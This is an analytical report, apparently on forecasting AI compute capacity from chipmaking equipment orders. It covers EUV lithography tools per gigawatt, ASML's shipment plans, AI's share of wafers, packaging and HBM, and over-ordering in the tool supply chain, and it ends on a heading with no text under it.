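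In October 2026 Lam Research forecast that WFE spending would rise from the mid-$150 billions in 2026 to more than $200 billion in 2027, but warned that shortages of clean-room space and some components could limit how much of the demand the industry could meet, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026). These shortages affect both terms in the formula's "max". Component shortages delay tools, and chipmakers without enough clean-room space may ask for later delivery. Toolmakers' 2027 billings could therefore fall short of forecasts even if demand is as strong as expected.

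Lam benefits when investors believe demand exceeds supply, but TSMC, which buys the tools, described the same constraints. Wei said in April that TSMC was speeding up clean-room construction and tool purchases, and that supply would stay very tight. Besides the fabs in Arizona and Japan, TSMC is adding a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2027. Tools meant for these fabs cannot add to AI chip output until production starts there.

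A boom can also shorten some stages. TSMC brought forward the schedule for its second Arizona fab, and it is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, which adds capacity without waiting for new machines. TSMC now expects its 2026 capex to be near the top of its $52 billion to $56 billion range, which Wei attributed to strong demand and the effort to bring in equipment sooner. Some of the increase may therefore be for tools that TSMC would otherwise have received in 2027.

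### More warning, a less certain date

A longer queue gives forecasters earlier notice. In the early case with a finished clean room, an order that takes six months to deliver comes 14 months before the first AI chips. If delivery takes 18 months and nothing else changes, the lead time grows to 26 months.

A longer queue makes an order's delivery date less certain, because the wait depends on how fast the toolmaker fills the orders ahead of it. If output could be 20% higher or lower than expected, a six-month queue would take between 5 and 7.5 months to clear, and an 18-month queue between 15 and 22.5 months, a range three times as wide. If ASML delivered 30% more than in 2025, in line with the expansion it plans for 2027, its 19-month backlog would clear in less than 15 months.

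Customers also have more time to change their minds. TSMC said in January 2026 that it now works with its customers at least two to three years in advance, so the demand forecast behind a tool order may be several years old when the first chips appear. If that forecast proves too high, the chipmaker can delay the fab, and a tool that arrives on schedule will produce nothing until the fab is ready.

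The lead from order to output may be longer partly because chipmakers are ordering earlier. TrendForce reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were exploring earlier orders in August 2026 to secure tools for several fab projects. If a chipmaker orders a tool six months earlier but the fab's opening date has not changed, the time from order to output grows by six months. A forecaster who used the old delay would expect the chips six months too early.

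## Converting lithography tools into gigawatts of AI chips

A forecaster who knows when a new tool will start work still has to estimate how much AI compute it will add. For most kinds of tool, outsiders can only guess. The estimate is easier for EUV lithography, because ASML is the only supplier and reports how many machines it ships, and analysts know roughly how many times each kind of wafer passes through them. In March 2026, Patel used such figures to estimate how many EUV tools are needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips, and how many gigawatts of chips the world's EUV tools could make in a year by 2030.

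### From one gigawatt to three and a half tools

Patel starts with a data centre that draws one gigawatt and runs on Nvidia's Rubin chips. To make those chips, fabs need about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV. In each of these passes, the tool exposes the whole wafer once through one mask. The 3-nanometre wafers therefore need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel estimates a total of roughly 2 million, including the other wafers.

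That leaves about 900,000 passes, and nearly all of them must be for memory. Even if each 5-nanometre wafer needed 20 passes, those wafers would account for only 120,000. The DRAM wafers would then take 780,000, or between four and five passes each. So memory makers carry out about two-fifths of the EUV passes needed for an AI chip, and EUV orders from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron matter almost as much for AI as TSMC's.

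Patel assumes that an EUV tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. With 8,760 hours in a year:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes per tool per year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. At $300 million to $400 million each, the tools cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. The same tools can make another gigawatt of chips the following year. AI companies could therefore afford far more EUV tools than ASML can build, so supply limits them much more than price does.

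### From 700 tools to 200 gigawatts a year

By Patel's count, fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. He expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030. That makes about 700 tools by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts at 3.5 tools per gigawatt.

The 200 gigawatts is a yearly rate of production, not the total capacity of the world's data centres. Reaching that rate would require every EUV tool to be used only for AI chips, which Patel does not expect.

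The date is also slightly early. A tool delivered during 2030 needs months of installation and qualification, so most of the chips made that year will come from tools in place by the end of 2029. On Patel's figures, there would be about 600 tools by then, enough for roughly 170 gigawatts.

The estimate is most useful for checking whether the AI industry's plans are feasible. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. That is about a quarter of the ceiling, and Patel considers it reasonable. But Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these plans total about 256 gigawatts a year, more than the world's EUV tools could supply even if they made only AI chips. If the figure of 3.5 tools per gigawatt is right, some of these companies will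 miss their targets.

### How firm the inputs are

Tool speed is the least certain input. ASML's current standard model can process 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on tool speed.

| Wafers per hour | Passes per tool per year | Tools per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 591,000 | 3.4 | 207 |
| 115 (half of ASML's current figure) | 907,000 | 2.2 | 317 |
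| 160 (ASML's previous model) | 1,261,000 | 1.6 | 442 |
| 230 (ASML's current model) | 1,813,000 | 1.1 | 635 |

Fabs will not reach the bottom row. A toolmaker's figure is the top speed under set conditions, and a layer with very fine features may need more light, which slows the machine down. Tools also stand idle between batches and spend time on test wafers, and many tools already in fabs are older and slower. These losses could plausibly halve the speed. Patel gives no breakdown to explain a cut of two-thirds, and he says he left out improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. Based on speed alone, the real ceiling is therefore more likely to be above 200 gigawatts than below it.

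New machines are also getting faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in the October results interview published as *ASML Holding NV* (2026) that in 2027 the company will introduce, at first in small quantities, a model that processes 260 wafers an hour.

Chipmakers keep adding EUV passes per wafer, however, which raises the number of tools needed per gigawatt. One more pass on each 3-nanometre wafer would add 55,000 passes per gigawatt, less than 3% of the total, while one more on each DRAM wafer would add 170,000, or 8.5%. Memory makers are now adding EUV passes by replacing multi-patterning, which prints one layer in several DUV exposures, with a single EUV exposure, according to the call transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If each DRAM wafer needed two more EUV passes, a gigawatt would take about four tools, and 700 tools would support only about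 177 gigawatts a year.

ASML expects logic and memory makers to need several EUV passes for some single layers over time, according to a longer transcript of the same call (StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). High NA machines could avoid this by printing finer patterns in one pass, but they will probably come too late to change the 2030 figure much. ASML expected to ship four or five in 2026. Intel already uses them for some of its PC processors, and Samsung plans to start high-volume production with them in 2028 and TSMC around 2030.

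Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, affects how many wafers a fab must start. If fabs got 10% more working chips from each logic and memory wafer, a gigawatt would need 1.8 million passes, or 3.1 tools, instead of 2 million passes. Yields usually improve as a process matures and drop again when chipmakers move to the next one, so they could be higher or lower by 2030.

Upgrades raise the maximum possible output without changing the number of tools. ASML offers them for every version of its standard EUV machines, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that customers wanted more capacity from their existing fabs as quickly as possible. If upgrades made 275 installed tools 15% faster, the gain would be equivalent to about 41 extra tools, almost two-thirds of ASML's standard EUV shipments for 2026, and would add 12 gigawatts a year at Patel's rate.

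In the near term, the assumption that every tool serves AI matters more than any engineering detail, because the four main AI chip designers used only about a ninth of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. If half of all EUV passes went to AI chips in 2030, Patel's figure would fall from 200 gigawatts to 100.

### Why gigawatts can mislead

EUV tools limit how many wafers fabs can process. The power the finished chips draw and the number of operations they perform depend on their design.

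A forecaster who looks only at gigawatts can miss a gain in computing capacity or mistake better efficiency for a loss. If Nvidia designed a chip that needed the same wafers as Rubin and drew the same power but worked twice as fast, it would still take 3.5 tools to make a gigawatt of these chips. The ceiling would stay at 200 gigawatts while the computing capacity doubled. If the new chip were instead only as fast as Rubin but drew half the power, the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips would make only half a gigawatt of the new ones. The ceiling would fall to 100 gigawatts with no loss of computing capacity.

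Chips have improved quickly. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7-nanometre process, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Patel puts Blackwell at roughly 1,000 to 2,000 trillion and its successor, Rubin, at roughly 5,000 trillion. Some of this gain comes from putting more silicon in each package and drawing more power, so the improvement per wafer or per watt is smaller. If operations per watt doubled every two years, for example, 200 gigawatts of chips made in 2030 would do the work of 800 gigawatts of 2026 chips.

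Counting operations also leaves out part of the improvement. Patel says Blackwell performs about 20 times better than its predecessor, Hopper, when running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, although the gap in raw operations is only two- or threefold. Both generations use the same process node. Much of the difference comes from faster connections between chips, which don't require more EUV passes.

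These connections also affect whether AI companies could get around the EUV limit by using older fabs. TSMC could make new AI chips on its 7-nanometre lines, and Patel thinks this might happen if compute became scarce enough. But each chip would do less, so a model would have to be spread over more of them. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and at about a tenth of that between racks. The chips would therefore spend more time waiting for data. Older fabs could still push AI compute past the EUV limit, but doing so would take a great deal of money and electricity.

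### ASML's plans since March

By July, ASML's plans exceeded Patel's forecast. Two consecutive increases of 30% would raise its output of standard EUV tools from about 65 in 2026 to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the numbers Dassen used on the July call.

ASML did not have orders for 110 tools in 2028, but Dassen said it was preparing anyway because customers' forecasts were so strong. Such soft orders therefore influence how many tools ASML can build well before they appear in its backlog.

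The capacity of the new tools will grow faster than their number. ASML expects to sell nearly all the remaining machines of its slowest current EUV model in 2026 and to ship faster ones in 2027. Dassen estimated that shipping 30% more tools in 2027 than in 2026 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 tools add. The total capacity of the world's EUV tools will grow much more slowly.

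In July, Dassen called 85 tools a good balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could produce. By 14 October, however, Fouquet expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

The statement is good evidence of what chipmakers were asking for in October, because ASML was planning to build more machines, which would cost it money if the demand did not last. ASML did stand to gain from telling customers and investors that its machines were scarce, and it had just finished negotiating higher prices with its main customers.

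The table below illustrates what these plans could mean for 2030. It starts from 275 tools, the middle of Patel's range, and assumes that no tools are retired. Patel gave no figures for 2028 and 2029, so the top row's figures for those years are interpolated. The other rows leave out High NA machines.

| Shipments | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Tools at end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year at 3.5 tools each |
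|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 70 | 80 | 87 | 95 | 103 | 710 | 203 |
| ASML's July plan, then no growth | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 755 | 216 |
| Growth of 30% every year | 65 | 85 | 110 | 143 | 186 | 864 | 247 |

ASML ships 81% more tools in 2030 in the bottom row than in the top row, but the installed total is only 22% higher. This is because the total includes the 275 tools that fabs already had and five years of shipments, which differ widely between rows only in the last two years. The difference is even smaller for chips made during 2030, since the bottom row has only 12% more tools than the top row at the end of 2029 (678 versus 607).

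For the same reason, even a large surge in orders changes the total number of tools slowly. If ASML doubled its 2028 shipments in the middle row from 110 to 220, the number of tools in 2030 would be only 15% higher. A forecast of the 2030 total can therefore be roughly right even if its estimate of ASML's growth is badly wrong.

The speed of the new tools makes a larger difference. ASML's current model is rated 44% faster than its predecessor. If all tools shipped from 2026 were 44% faster in practice than those already installed, the three ceilings would rise to about 257, 276 and 320 gigawatts a year. Patel's shipments alone would then just cover the 256 gigawatts that Altman, Musk, Anthropic and Google reportedly want, again only if every EUV tool made nothing but AI chips. The total wafers-per-hour capacity of the tools ASML ships each year is therefore a better guide to AI compute than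 the number of tools.

### What limits ASML

Floor space is not the main obstacle for now. Fouquet said ASML could achieve both 30% increases within its existing clean rooms. It is moving prototypes and research machines out of its assembly bays and cutting the time it takes to build each machine. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but the two increases do not depend on it.

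ASML's harder problem is needing more of every major part at once. Cymer, a subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, which fires a laser at tiny droplets of tin so that they give off EUV light. A plant in Connecticut makes the stage that carries the mask. This stage and the one carrying the wafer must stay aligned to within a few nanometres while moving in opposite directions at accelerations of about nine times gravity.

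The German company Carl Zeiss makes the optics. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so each tool uses mirrors instead, about 18 by Patel's count. Building 65 tools a year therefore takes about 1,170 mirrors, and building 110 takes almost 2,000. A slight error in curve or coating can make a mirror useless. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and their skills take a long time to learn. ASML also has more than 10,000 other suppliers, some of them indirect.

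Dassen said ASML and its suppliers have already invested in the parts that take longest to make, and the 2027 and 2028 increases draw on that investment. This helps explain how ASML could plan for 110 tools in 2028 when Patel had expected little more than 100 by 2030. Patel was right that the supply chain is hard to expand, but he underestimated how much slack it had.

ASML can also restrict supply by underestimating demand. In 2025 it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, than customers wanted in 2026. Shipments were low in the first half of 2026, and ASML had to catch up in the second. It expected to ship about 130 that year, roughly as many as in 2025, and plans the same two 30% increases as for EUV.

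A shortage of DUV machines would not show up in Patel's calculation, even though about 50 of the 70 lithography rounds on a 3-nanometre wafer use DUV.

### Etch, deposition and the cost of capacity

Etch and deposition tools have no equivalent of the 3.5-tool figure. Several companies sell them in many versions, and mostly report revenue rather than the number of machines sold. A wafer goes through thousands of process steps, and the time each etch or deposition step takes depends on the material and the depth, so two fabs with the same output may need different numbers of machines. Much of the spending on these tools is also for making storage memory, which AI processors do not need next to them.

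Etch and deposition orders can fall even as a fab becomes more capable. Multi-patterning needs extra etch and deposition steps between exposures. When a memory maker replaces multi-patterning with a single EUV exposure, some of its spending moves from etch and deposition tools to lithography, as Fouquet pointed out on the July call. A forecaster who converted etch orders into wafers at a fixed rate would mistake this shift for a cut in capacity.

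The usual alternative is to divide the cost of a fab by the number of wafers it can process in a month. In May 2020 TSMC announced that it planned to spend about $12 billion on its first Arizona fab, which would process 20,000 wafers a month on its 5-nanometre process. In February 2022 it estimated the capital cost of its first fab in Japan at about $8.6 billion, for 55,000 wafers a month on processes from 12 to 28 nanometres. The table compares these figures with the cost of EUV tools alone, calculated from Patel's figures for tool speed and number of passes, at $350 million a tool.

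| Process | What the cost covers | Cost per 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 28 nanometres | Whole fab | $156 million |
| 5 nanometres | Whole fab | $600 million |
| 3 nanometres | EUV tools only | About $140 million |
| DRAM, at five EUV passes | EUV tools only | About $35 million |

The whole-fab costs are planned spending and include buildings as well as tools. The Arizona figure also reflects American construction costs and the fab's small size, and TSMC later expanded the project well beyond the original plan. Even so, capacity at 5 nanometres cost almost four times as much as the same capacity on the older processes.

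Making a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year takes 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, or about 4,600 a month. A fab of that size would cost about $2.8 billion at the 5-nanometre cost, and probably more at 3 nanometres. This excludes the memory fabs, but it is still small compared with the $50 billion data centre that the chips would fill each year.

Total equipment spending is a poor guide to chip output because the cost of capacity varies so much between fabs. SEMI forecasts $78 billion of spending on foundry and logic tools in 2026. That would buy capacity for 130,000 wafers a month at TSMC's 5-nanometre cost, or 500,000 at the cost of the Japanese fab, though none of those 500,000 would be suitable for a chip like Rubin.

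## Why AI compute can grow faster than equipment spending

Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment grew by 15% in 2025. Sales of AI compute in the first three quarters of 2025 were up about 180% from the same period in 2024. Equipment mostly determines how many wafers fabs can process. AI compute also depends on how many of those wafers go to AI chips, how many working chips each wafer yields and how much work each chip does.

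### Four factors

These quantities multiply:

C = W × s × n × p

Here C is the AI compute added in a year and W is the number of wafers that fabs produce. The AI share, s, is the fraction of those wafers used for AI chips. The last two factors are n, the number of working chips per wafer, and p, the performance of each chip.

Because the factors multiply, their percentage growth rates do not add up. If wafer output rises by 50% and the AI share by 60%, compute rises by 140%, not 110%. Logarithms do add up:

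growth in ln C = growth in ln W + growth in ln s + growth in ln n + growth in ln p

In the example, 0.41 + 0.47 = 0.88, so wafer output accounts for 0.41/0.88, or 47%, of the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly breaks down the growth of the largest AI machines, whose performance doubled every nine months as their owners bought more chips and better ones.

Tool orders are mainly useful for estimating W. They are a poor guide to the AI share, because TSMC can use the same lithography machine for phone processors one month and AI chips the next. They help somewhat in estimating n and p, since better inspection tools raise yields and newer lithography allows smaller transistors, but chip design affects n and p at least as much.

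The formula describes one input at a time. Processor wafers, HBM and packaging each have their own capacity and AI share, and the scarcest of them limits the total.

### How Epoch AI measured the AI share

In May 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. Chipmakers don't disclose these amounts, so Epoch AI inferred them from chip sales.

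Epoch AI first estimates the total supply. For wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, so the global figure is about 445,000. The study uses analysts' estimates of monthly capacity for CoWoS and the size of the market in dollars for HBM.

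The next step is to estimate how many chips each designer sold per quarter and move them back to the quarter when their parts were probably used. The study adds chips that designers had made but not sold, including some that export rules had stranded in warehouses. It then converts chips into wafers:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × yield × packaging yield)

Packaging yield matters because a failed package ruins a working processor. If a wafer holds 30 chips, 70% of them work, and 95% of those survive packaging, then 100,000 finished chips require about 5,000 wafers.

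The table's figure for the AI share of CoWoS in 2024 is a minimum because it counts only the wafers used by Nvidia, AMD and Google.

| Component | Spending in 2024 ($ billion) | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Growth | AI share in 2024 | AI share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers (3 to 5 nm) | 3.1 | 7.0 | 126% | 7.1% | About 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 108% | At least 82% | About 87% |
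| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 160% | About 66% | About 90% |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 89% | | |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | 137% | | |

Spending on components grew about nine times as fast as equipment sales, and HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. These are dollar figures, so they include price changes.

The wafer share depends somewhat on the method. Epoch AI's combined figure for the two years, 11%, is slightly above both annual figures in the table. In March 2026, Epoch AI had estimated 12% for 2025, assuming that fabs make processors 16 weeks before the chips are sold, instead of 10. The longer gap meant comparing AI demand with an earlier and smaller supply of wafers. Both estimates for 2025 imply that the four designers used about 400,000 wafers.

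Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's study. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, counted 4 to 12% fewer 3-nanometre wafers per quarter in 2025 than Epoch AI did. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, but its 2025 figure for Google's chips was 19% higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI considers its annual totals more reliable than its quarterly ones. These differences are too small to change the main finding that AI chips used most of the world's HBM and CoWoS but only a small part of its leading-edge wafers.

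AI chips' share of wafers is even smaller if older processes are included. The analyst Ben Bajarin estimates that AI chips made up less than 0.2% of all wafers started in 2024 but brought in about 20% of chip revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Total equipment spending covers tools for all those wafers.

### Where the growth in 2025 came from

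The sales data in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* make it possible to estimate all four factors. The data measure compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

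The four designers sold chips with the combined computing power of about 3.3 million H100s in the first three quarters of 2024 and 9.3 million in the same period of 2025. The number of chips rose by only 26%, from 5.6 million to 7.1 million, while the average chip's computing power rose from 0.58 to 1.31 H100-equivalents.

| Factor | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | Logarithm | Share of the growth in compute | Basis |
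|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | × 1.53 | 0.43 | 41% | Estimated from TSMC's revenue |
| AI share | × 1.41 | 0.34 | 33% | Epoch AI's model |
| Chips sold per AI wafer | × 0.58 | −0.54 | −52% | What remains after the other factors |
| Performance per chip | × 2.25 | 0.81 | 78% | Estimated sales and published specifications |
| AI compute sold | × 2.83 | 1.04 | 100% | Estimated sales |

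The increase in wafers accounts for about two-fifths of the growth. If the AI share and the chips had stayed the same, compute would have risen by 53% instead of 183%.

The last two factors largely offset each other. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain two large pieces of silicon (dies) where the H100 has one, so a wafer yields fewer chips but each chip does more. Together, the two factors raised compute per wafer by 31%. The chips' specifications give a similar figure. A B200, an early Blackwell model, counts as 2.5 H100s and has two dies of about the H100's size, so each die provides about 26% more compute than the H100's.

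The estimates combine wafer and share figures for full years with compute figures for only three quarters. Using wafers from only the first three quarters would raise the wafers' part of the growth from 41% to 48%. Nvidia also reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025, which used up wafers without adding to sales, so the real gain in compute per wafer was probably above 31%.

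The mix of chips changed too. The 2024 total includes 750,000 older Amazon chips, each with about a fifth of the computing power of an H100, and the 2025 total includes none. Epoch AI is least sure of its Amazon figures, and its component study later roughly halved the estimate of 2025 sales for Amazon's newer chip, Trainium2. With the lower estimate, compute would have grown 2.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

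Performance also depends on what the chips are used for. Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Li's index of agent capacity also counts memory and the connections between chips. Wafers would explain an even smaller part of the growth in that index.

### Why wafer output also outgrew equipment sales

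Leading-edge wafer output rose by 53% in 2025, more than three times as fast as equipment sales. This is possible because each year's equipment sales add to the tools fabs already have. If a chipmaker has 100 tools and buys 20 every year, its spending does not grow, but its capacity grows by 20% in the first year. A forecaster can use growth in spending to tell whether capacity is growing faster or slower than before. To predict capacity itself, the forecaster has to compare the spending with the existing stock of tools.

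TSMC's example shows that AI compute can grow for years without a rise in tool spending. The company's capex did not pass its previous peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). By then, the AI boom had lasted more than two years. AI compute sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster watching TSMC's capex in 2023 and 2024 would have missed this growth.

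Changes in equipment spending also varied widely by region. In 2025, spending rose by 90% in Taiwan to $31.5 billion, but stayed at about $49 billion in China, the largest market (SEMI, April 2026). Taiwan's increase was a much better sign of investment in AI than the 15% increase worldwide. But most of the tools Taiwan bought that year arrived too late to make chips sold in 2025, so they do not explain that year's jump in wafers. TSMC was still increasing 3-nanometre production on lines it had equipped earlier, and world output on that process rose by 79%.

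### From packaging to memory to wafers

CoWoS capacity was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98–99% of it. TSMC's capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. From the second quarter of 2025, the designers' share of capacity fell to 83–86%, although they were packaging more chips.

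This expansion barely changed total equipment sales. Growth rates from SEMI imply that sales of all packaging and assembly tools rose from about $5.1 billion in 2024 to $6.1 billion in 2025. That increase was less than 1% of total equipment sales. A forecaster would have learned more from TSMC's orders for CoWoS tools than from all other equipment orders combined.

HBM then became the bottleneck. The four designers' share of the HBM market rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the rise came from US export controls, which cut off Chinese buyers. Most of the extra demand came from an increase in memory per chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in the original H100.

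In 2026 the shortage spread to 3-nanometre wafers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon had made most of their AI chips on 5-nanometre processes, including the variant TSMC sells as 4-nanometre, and are now moving to 3 nanometres. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures also include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%.

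TSMC has expanded quickly but has not caught up with demand. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), relaying Chinese trade press, put the company's 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, 20 to 31% more than Epoch AI's estimate of monthly output at the end of 2025. It also reported that customers still could not get all the wafers they wanted and that TSMC planned to raise prices by up to 15%. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* estimated that TSMC's wafer supply was 20 to 25% short of what customers would buy if there were no limits, but called the estimate "a difficult exercise".

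Wafer scarcity also affects how to read packaging orders. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC now plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of 3-nanometre wafers it expects to have, because extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. A pause in orders for packaging tools could therefore mean wafers are short, even while demand for AI chips is still rising.

### Whether the link is getting tighter

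As AI's share of an input rises, AI companies can take less of it from other buyers. Once AI uses nearly all of it, AI chip output can grow only if capacity grows or each chip needs less of the input. Equipment orders should then become a better guide to AI compute.

The largest increase still available from a higher share is 1/s. The table applies this to each input.

| Input | AI share | Largest further increase from share alone |
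|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3 to 5 nm, 2025 | About 10% | 10-fold |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2026 estimate | Just under 60% | 1.7-fold |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2027 estimate | 86% | 1.16-fold |
| CoWoS, last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 1.19-fold |
| HBM, last quarter of 2025 | 97% | 1.03-fold |

Suppose 3-nanometre capacity grows by 25% a year and compute per wafer by 31%, as in 2025. If AI's share of that capacity rises from 60% to 86% in a year, AI compute grows 2.3-fold, and new capacity accounts for about a quarter of the growth. If the share then stays at 86%, AI compute grows 1.6-fold the next year, and new capacity accounts for 45% of the growth. Nvidia's move to a finer process with Rubin could raise compute per wafer by much more than 31%, which would again weaken the link between equipment spending and AI compute.

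The 2026 data fit this argument only loosely. Year-over-year growth in equipment billings rose from 23% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to EconoTimes. AI compute has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023. The two growth rates have therefore moved closer together, as the argument predicts.

The tools billed in the third quarter will make few chips before 2027, so they cannot have affected compute sales in 2026. AI still used less than a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2024, so a lack of wafers to take from other buyers cannot explain the slowdown after 2023 either. Shortages of packaging and HBM are more likely causes, along with the unusual surge in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

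Shipments of Google's chips are evidence against a tight link between equipment spending and AI compute in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 65% more in the third quarter than in the second, during the wafer shortage. TSMC's capacity cannot have grown that much in three months, so Google must have received a larger share of the wafers, or Broadcom must have shipped chips it had started or stored earlier. Some of the wafers might otherwise have gone to other AI companies, in which case they did not add to total AI compute.

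AI companies can also outbid phone and PC makers for wafers, which is why Epoch AI considered wafers a softer limit than HBM or packaging in 2024 and 2025. Wafers account for a small part of an AI chip's price. The four designers spent about $7 billion on them in all of 2025, while Nvidia's customers paid roughly $81 billion for two Blackwell models in the first three quarters. Even if wafer prices doubled, AI chips would remain very profitable.

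TSMC has been shifting towards AI chip buyers for years. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 36% of its revenue in 2020 to 58% in 2025, while smartphones fell from 46% to 29%, according to a SemiAnalysis article on Apple and TSMC. Phone makers were still due to receive about 437,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of those wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. The TPUs would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents without any new lithography machines.

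AI companies may not have to outbid phone makers for these wafers. AI's demand for memory has made phones more expensive to build, and Chiam and colleagues expected phone sales to fall by a low double-digit percentage. Phone makers would then need fewer processors.

The extra processors would still need HBM, which is harder to get by taking capacity from other products. Memory makers can move DRAM production from laptops and phones to HBM, but the same wafers then hold only a quarter to a third as many bits. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but converting it would provide only about 20 to 27% more HBM. Their central forecast is a fall of 10 to 15%, which would free less.

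Offering higher prices is also less effective for securing memory than for securing wafers. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it earns memory makers about as much as HBM does under existing contracts, or more. AI companies would therefore have to pay more than the contracted price to persuade memory makers to switch production to HBM. AI companies can probably afford this, but each wafer moved to HBM makes ordinary DRAM scarcer and more expensive, which raises the price they have to offer for HBM.

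Outbidding other buyers also adds less supply as the AI share rises. If AI uses 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, buying all the rest would raise the supply for AI by only 16%, which is less than TSMC added in the first half of 2026. AI companies could still compete with phone makers for 2-nanometre wafers, and TSMC can convert more 5-nanometre lines. Forecasters therefore need to track the AI share of each process separately, because AI supply can closely follow tool orders at 3 nanometres while it can still grow faster than them at 2.

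## Over-ordering, cancellation and the boom-bust cycle

Tool orders predict AI compute only if chipmakers order what they need and take delivery, even at 3 nanometres, where AI chips make up most of the output. Chipmakers often ask for more tools than they need when supply is scarce, and they postpone or cancel orders if demand is weaker than expected.

Over-ordering starts with soft orders, the forecasts that chipmakers share with toolmakers and can still withdraw. An honest forecast helps both sides, because the toolmaker can buy parts in time. But the chipmaker has a reason to exaggerate, because a delay in installing a fab's capacity is expensive, while a soft order for a tool it turns out not to need costs it nothing. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) cites an industry estimate that each hour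 of delay costs more than $100,000, or over $72 million a month.

Scarcity makes over-ordering worse. If a chipmaker needs eight tools but expects the toolmaker to fill only 80% of every customer's request, it will ask for ten. If all customers do the same, total requests rise by 25% although no fab needs an extra tool. Researchers call this forecast inflation. A toolmaker that suspects forecast inflation will wait for a signed order before starting work, which delays tools even for customers who requested only what they needed.

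### How a small rise in demand becomes a large order

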